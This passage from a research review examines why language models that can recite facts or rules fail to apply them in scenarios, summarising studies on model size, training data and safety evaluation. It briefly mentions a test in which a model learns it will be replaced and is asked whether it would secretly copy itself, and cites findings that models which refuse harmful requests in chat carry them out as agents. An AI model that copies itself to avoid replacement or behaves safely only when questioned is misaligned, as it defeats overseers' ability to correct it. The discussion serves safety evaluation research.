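A small gap is not necessarily a good sign either. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview committed to a course of action far more often than most of the other models, but often chose the wrong one. It acted unsafely or too early on 20.9% of the guideline questions, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the seven more cautious models.

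The models had more trouble deciding which section of the guidelines applied than choosing between treatments within a section. For 77% of the questions that required sending a patient to a different section, none of the nine models answered correctly, compared with 22% of the questions about treatments within a section. GPT-5.5 did best on the questions that required changing sections, with 14.0% correct. These failures happen before a model has a rule to apply, so they are more consistent with failing to recall the rule than with misapplying it.

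### Describing an action and taking it

All these studies infer what a model will do from what it writes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that answers about described scenarios are poor evidence of how an agent will act. An agent here is a language model together with software that feeds it information, gives it tools and carries out its commands. They identify four differences between answering a question and acting as an agent:

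- **Inputs:** a scenario is short and highlights the facts that matter, while an agent has to find them among many others.
- **Outputs:** a question often offers a few fixed answers, while an agent builds up complex actions from many small ones.
- **Interaction:** a question usually calls for one response, while an agent reacts to the results of its earlier actions.
- **Processing:** an agent's software may add memory, planning and prompts that change how the model reasons.

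In their example of a scenario, a model learns that its company will replace it tomorrow and has to say whether it would secretly copy itself. In the agent's version, the news is in an email among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. The scenario makes it much easier to notice what matters. So does the story about Ines, which contains only a few facts, nearly all of them relevant. An agent managing her company's accounts might have to piece together the same situation from hundreds of invoices and emails.

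Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite research in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried them out when acting as agents. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in conversation but not in agent tasks. They describe the evidence as preliminary and the question as open.

Their argument is more about what models tend to do than what they can do. The software around a model can either improve or reduce its ability. In a study they cite, a model with tools correctly answered 27.3% of a set of questions about dates, while a similar model without tools correctly answered 3.9%. A scenario test could therefore underestimate an agent's competence even if it overestimates the agent's caution.

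The poker results need not contradict Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young. The models nearly always did what they announced, but they announced their decisions during an actual hand, just before acting, which is a different task from predicting one's behaviour in an imagined situation. Alt's robot study is closer to the comparison Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young have in mind, because it presented the same hazards both as chat questions and in a simulator. Dangerous actions were much more common in the simulator overall, but the two GPT models rarely took them in any version, so their chat answers were a fairly good guide to what they did with the robot arm.

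## Whether model size or training data sets the gap

The explanations so far cover what goes wrong in a single answer, but not why some models fail on scenarios more often than others. The main candidate explanations are the model's size and the text it learned from. Size means the number of parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts. A "7B" model has 7 billion of them.

On the capacity view, size matters most. Even a small model can store the definition of a sunk cost, but to advise Ines it has to keep track of the €400,000, the €60,000 and the hotels' plans while it applies the rule. If small models lack the capacity to do this, the gap should narrow as models grow.

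On the data view, the gap comes from what models read. Textbooks and websites often define the sunk cost fallacy, and they usually label their examples. Stories like Ines's, where nobody names the error, are probably much rarer. On this view, training on varied applications would make up for that shortage, but adding parameters would not.

Comparing released models cannot separate the two views, because developers change size, training text and later training together. Neurology scores rose sharply between the first Gemini and Gemini 2.5, but all three may have changed. Computing power depends on both model size and the amount of text, so we can't use its weak correlation with SAGE-Eval scores to determine which of the two matters. Models of different sizes from one family make a fairer comparison, although a developer may still train the small ones differently. The best evidence comes from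 experiments in which researchers control the training text.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) is an early study and the closest to a direct comparison of size and data. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, including the person's birth date, university and employer. They then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the same questions about the other half.

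| What the model had read about each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words, facts in the same order | 41% |
| One biography with its sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

The model in the first row had memorised its biographies almost perfectly, but it had not learned their contents as facts about people. A probe could detect someone's employer only about 2% of the time until just before the biography mentioned it. In the model trained on five varied biographies of each person, the probe could detect the employer almost every time as soon as the person's name appeared.

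A larger model did not solve the problem. The models in the table had 124 million parameters, and one with 682 million still failed after 1,350 passes over the single biographies, compared with 540 for a smaller model. Varying the wording and order therefore helped more than using over five times as many parameters. However, the researchers trained the largest model only on single biographies, and the small model already scored 96.6% with varied ones, so a larger model could hardly have improved on that. The questions also test recall but not application, because each answer is a fact exactly as the biography gives it.

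Two other results suggest that a model doesn't need extra training examples for every fact. A model trained from the start on a mix of one biography per person and questions about half of the people correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. Varying the biographies of only some people also raised accuracy on questions about the rest. If concepts work the same way, unlabelled examples of some concepts could help a model use others.

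In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) added a small step of application. They took models that could give nearly everyone's birth date and university subject. They fine-tuned them to say whether a person's birth month was an even number, or which of two people had studied the "luckier" subject in an invented ranking of 100. Some versions of the model answered immediately, while others first wrote down the month or the subjects.

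| Question | People used in fine-tuning | Baseline | Immediate answer | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even birth month? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Even birth month? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Luckier subject? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

Training helped with the months, but learning a rule about only 12 of them took a very large amount of it. For the subjects, immediate answers were still barely better than guessing, even with 2.5 million examples and a model 5.5 times as large.

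Having the model write the fact first made far more difference. After fine-tuning on 10,000 people, it wrote the correct month 91.0% of the time. If it always judged the month correctly when it had written the right one, and was right half the time when it hadn't, it would score 91.0% + 9.0%/2 = 95.5%. It actually scored 94.2%, so most of the remaining errors came from recalling the wrong month.

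Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that larger models might not overcome this weakness. They also found it in the 2023 version of GPT-4, which could give the birth dates of the people in their test but compared those from 1900 to 1910 correctly only 52.3% of the time when it didn't write out its steps. Today's leading models usually reason in writing before they answer, so the result now matters mainly for interpreting tests that forbid written reasoning.

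### Ten models trained on the same invented facts

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more model sizes in *Memorization ≠ Understanding*. They fine-tuned ten models from three families on 500 invented facts, each worded in ten ways. In one fact, a film director called Paxton pitches a movie idea to Helen, a producer, and Blake, an actor. The researchers then tested whether the models could complete the training sentences and answer 1,581 questions about the roles in them, such as who the director was.

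These are the shares of answers that exactly matched the expected text. For the last column, the researchers added 30% of the role questions to the training data and tested the models on the rest.

| Model | Training sentences | Role questions | Gap | Role questions after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 77% | 10% | 67 points | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 81% | 14% | 67 points | 18% |
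| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 14% | 70 points | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86% | 20% | 66 points | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 87% | 20% | 67 points | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79% | 14% | 65 points | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 19% | 63 points | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 24% | 60 points | 31% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76% | 16% | 60 points | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76% | 19% | 57 points | 31% |

Larger models generally did better on the role questions, but they also memorised more, so the gap hardly changed. It was 67 points for both the smallest Qwen model and one 28 times its size. Measured in log-odds, the gap was 3.4 for the smallest Qwen model and 3.3 for the largest. The gap narrowed with size by 5 points in the Llama models and 3 points in the Gemma models.

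The last column adds training on role questions, which raised the smallest Qwen model's score by 6 points and the largest one's by 5. The largest model led by 10 points before this training and by 9 after it. Size and training both helped, and neither effect seemed to depend on the other.

Practice may have helped mostly by giving the model another chance to learn the facts, rather than by teaching it to apply them. There were about three role questions per fact, so if the researchers chose the practice questions at random, about half of the test questions (1 − 0.7² = 51%) concerned a fact that also appeared in a practice question. A practice question about the director, for example, repeats the names of the producer and the actor. Putting all the questions about a fact in either the practice set or the test set would prevent this overlap.

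The original gap is also hard to interpret. The researchers split each training sentence at its first verb and trained the models to produce the second part from the first. The sentence about Paxton, for example, trained a model to produce "Helen" and "Blake" but not "Paxton". Models are known to have trouble answering in the opposite direction from their training, which is called the reversal curse. Ma and colleagues reply that their ten wordings did not follow a fixed order. That reduces this problem, but measuring what remains would require separate scores for answers that appeared after the verb and answers that did not.

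Exact matching probably also makes the gap look larger. The models often added irrelevant text to their answers, and a correct name followed by extra words would count as wrong. The largest Qwen model scored 0.39 on the role questions when measured by shared words, about twice its exact-match score of 0.20.

The researchers also trained a probe to tell whether a role and a name belonged together, and it did poorly at every model size. Their main probe was badly suited to this task because it scores the role and the name separately, then adds the two scores. Suppose "director" belongs with "Paxton" and "producer" with "Helen". The two correct pairs have the same combined score as the two incorrect ones, director–Helen and producer–Paxton, because both totals contain the same four scores. The probe therefore can't put both correct pairs above a threshold and both incorrect ones below it, unless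 the model's activations already mark the match in some other way. The researchers report that more flexible probes supported the same conclusion, which is better evidence.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

Ma and colleagues' models may have been unable to work out who the director was at all, or unable to do so only from memory. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared these two situations in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning.

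In one test, the model learned that Daphne Barrington was the director of "A Journey Through Time", then had to pick her name from four options when given the description. When the prompt contained all the information, it was right almost every time. When it had learned the information through fine-tuning instead, it was almost always wrong, even though random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. It tended to pick names it had been trained to produce, regardless of the question.

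A richer test used 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of real ones. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and warm-blooded became "rony". Given that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, a model had to infer that gruds are rony. The model again did better overall with the information in its prompt, although fine-tuning alone now produced some correct reversals. The researchers suggest that related facts gave the model another way to infer the answer.

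They then had a language model write down what followed from the training documents, and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Performance improved on every kind of question and often exceeded what the model achieved with the documents in its prompt. Because the documents already implied these inferences, adding them changed the form of the information but not its content, which supports the data view.

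Some of this success may have come from putting the test answers into the training data. A model trained on "gruds are rony" no longer has to infer it. This is a sensible way to teach a fixed body of facts, but nobody can write down every situation in which sunk costs might matter. The hardest test questions were about categories for which the documents gave only one fact. Even putting the documents in the prompt helped little on these questions.

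Lampinen and colleagues repeated the test with a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. Adding inferences to the training data helped both models. But on some questions, including those that combined two facts, the smaller model did worse with the documents in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning. We would expect this on the capacity view, because the prompt contained everything the smaller model needed and it still had trouble combining the parts. However, the prompt was long and full of nonsense words, and in a separate test nonsense names alone made the larger model much worse at using its prompt. A story as short as Ines's would be much less demanding.

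#### Naming the type of problem first

A smaller experiment came closer to testing whether a model can apply a rule to new cases. The researchers invented "derivatoids", which resemble derivatives in calculus but follow different rules. For example, bˣ becomes xᵇ, sin becomes "meep", and the sum of two expressions becomes the difference of their derivatoids. The researchers gave the model a few worked examples, then had it transform combinations of expressions it had not seen together.

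With few examples, the model did better when the examples were in the prompt than when it was trained on them. Training on eight examples worked better if each answer began with a remark such as "This looks like a Exponential function multiplied by a Trigonometric function." Putting the remark after the answer did not help.

The remarks helped when they came before the answer but not after it, which matters for the data view. If they had simply taught the model more about each example, we might expect them to help in either position. The researchers suggest two possible reasons for the difference. The remarks may work mostly as written reasoning, with the model naming the type of problem before solving it. Or a remark that begins "This looks like" may make too little sense after the answer to teach the model much. For Ines, the equivalent would be training a model to write "this is a decision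 about sunk costs" before giving advice. The evidence is preliminary. The benefit was smaller with four examples, and similar remarks written by a language model did not help.

### Training models to mention safety facts

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, mentioned earlier, tested whether practice with some facts helps a model use others. It trained on SAGE-Eval prompts about 54 safety facts concerning medicines, older people, chemicals and computer security. The test used 50 other facts, about animals, children and the outdoors.

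The method uses two copies of a model. One copy, the student, sees only the user's question. The other, the teacher, also sees the relevant safety fact and never changes. The student writes an answer, and for each token in it, training computes

log p − log q

where p is the probability the student gave that token and q is the probability the teacher gives it. A large positive value means that a model with the fact in view would probably not have written the token, so training makes the student less likely to write it again. Gao and colleagues' matching method works on a similar principle. The alternative was ordinary fine-tuning, in which the student learned to copy answers that the teacher had written in advance.

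One test question was a request for a recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. A small Qwen model supplied one after ordinary fine-tuning, but after consistency training it declined and explained that whole cherry tomatoes are a choking hazard. Across the test, consistency training outperformed ordinary fine-tuning with two of the three models and matched it with the third.

It also matters whether a model trains on its own answers or copies someone else's. Both methods used the same facts and questions, so the difference in results can't come from which applications the models saw. This complicates the view that training data sets the gap, since two models with the same training examples may learn to use their knowledge to different degrees.

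The score in this test depends heavily on consistency. It averages the share of facts passed at nine thresholds, six of which require a good answer to at least 84% of a fact's prompts. A model that gave a good answer to 90% of the prompts about every fact would pass four thresholds and score 0.44. At 97%, it would pass six and score 0.67. A higher score may mean that a model has become more reliable with facts it already mentioned most of the time.

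A model could also score better by warning people about everything. To check for this, the researchers asked harmless questions on similar topics, such as which snacks suit a 12-month-old. After consistency training, Llama 3.1 8B's score on these questions fell from 0.89 to 0.81, while the other two models' scores did not fall. But an answer to a harmless question fails only if it is a one-sentence refusal, so a model that added a needless choking warning to every recipe would get a perfect score. The main test counts refusals as good answers, so neither test can distinguish a model that recognises danger from one that has become much more cautious.

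None of these results separates the effect of model size from that of training data. The three models ranged from 4 billion to about 20 billion parameters, but they came from different developers, so a difference between them could have many causes.

### Adding medical scenarios to the training data

*SAGE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to SAGE-Eval, tested the data view more directly by removing scenarios from a model's training. It used a 4B Qwen model to write medical questions from MeSH, a public dictionary of medical terms. Some questions concern a single concept, such as which change in the body is associated with chronic pain. Others combine several concepts in a case, such as a 42-year-old woman with an aching forearm and a firm, smooth lump on her wrist, which the model has to diagnose as a ganglion cyst.

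The researchers trained a fresh 4B model on 10,000 of these questions, then repeated the training without one of the two kinds, keeping the total at 10,000.

| Training questions | Average of five tests | MedQA | Medical part of GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 68.1% | 70.1% | 61.5% |
| No scenarios | 66.1% | 69.8% | 55.6% |
| No single-concept questions | 66.2% | 66.7% | 60.0% |

Removing either the scenarios or the single-concept questions lowered the average by about 2 points. If training data sets the gap, we would expect removing scenarios to hurt most on MedQA, whose questions come from medical licensing exams and mostly describe patients. It made almost no difference there, while removing the single-concept questions lowered the score by 3.4 points. Scenarios seemed to matter more on the medical part of GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, where removing them lowered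 the score by 5.9 points. But the published percentages imply that this part had only 390 questions, so the drop has a margin of error of about 7 points.

The average is not strong evidence for scenarios either. Two changes to the method that kept both kinds of question lowered it by 1.3 and 1.7 points, so a loss of 2 points could reflect less variety in general.

Li and colleagues also compared their method with others that turn reference texts into questions. One of these produced 230,000 questions from MeSH definitions, but a model trained on them averaged only 46.3%. The researchers argue that such methods teach simple recall and neglect reasoning. However, a model trained on 10,000 of their own single-concept questions, with no scenarios, averaged 66.1%. This suggests that most of the 20-point difference has another cause, such as the quality of the questions or the worked reasoning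 that accompanies them.

### An experiment that could separate the two views

A better test would vary size and data independently, using invented concepts that no model could have met before. Here is one possible concept:

> A sale is *dorvic* if the seller goes on using the thing after selling it and the buyer pays in instalments. The buyer in a dorvic sale may cancel within 30 days. No other buyer may cancel.

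The factual question would ask what a dorvic sale is. A scenario question would leave out the word:

> Marta sells Jonas her boat for ten monthly payments but still takes it fishing every weekend. On day 20, Jonas wants to cancel. May he?

He may, but he could not if Marta had handed over the boat and never used it again. Each scenario should have a reversed version like this, as the story about Ines did.

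The experimenters would take a small and a large model from one family, preferably two pretrained on the same text, and train two versions of each. One version would train on 20 differently worded definitions of every concept. The other would train on 10 definitions and 10 short stories that never use the word "dorvic", in which a buyer cancels or tries to and fails. Both versions would train on the same number of words. Training would continue until all four models answered about 95% of the factual questions correctly, because otherwise a difference in scenario scores might only reflect how well each model had learned the definitions.

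Suppose the small model scores 50% on the scenarios after reading only definitions, which is what guessing would give. These invented scores illustrate what might happen in the other three cases:

| | Small, definitions only | Small, with stories | Large, definitions only | Large, with stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only size matters | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Only data matters | 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
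| Both help separately | 50% | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Stories help only large models | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |

The results for Ma and colleagues' Qwen models resemble the third row, though with much smaller gains. The pattern in the last row is the easiest to miss, because an experiment with only a small model would make stories look useless, and one that gave both models only definitions would make size look useless.

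The experimenters would tell the last two rows apart by comparing how much the stories helped each model. In the third row, the stories add 15 points at both sizes. In the fourth, they add 30 points for the large model and none for the small one. With 400 independent questions per model, the margin of error on this comparison would be about 9 points, which is small enough to distinguish the rows, but with 100 questions it would be about 19. Since scenarios about the same concept are not independent, the experiment would need a few hundred concepts.

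The experimenters should also repeat the scenarios with the definition in the prompt. If the small model still failed, it would probably have trouble combining the parts of the case, which would fit the capacity view. If it succeeded, the problem would be recalling the rule, and more stories might help.

Finally, only half of the concepts should have stories in the training data. A model could read stories about boats and instalments and learn when buyers may cancel, without connecting this to the definition of a dorvic sale. Its scores would then improve only for the concepts with stories. If they also improved for concepts it knew only from definitions, it would have learned something more general from the stories about using what it has read.
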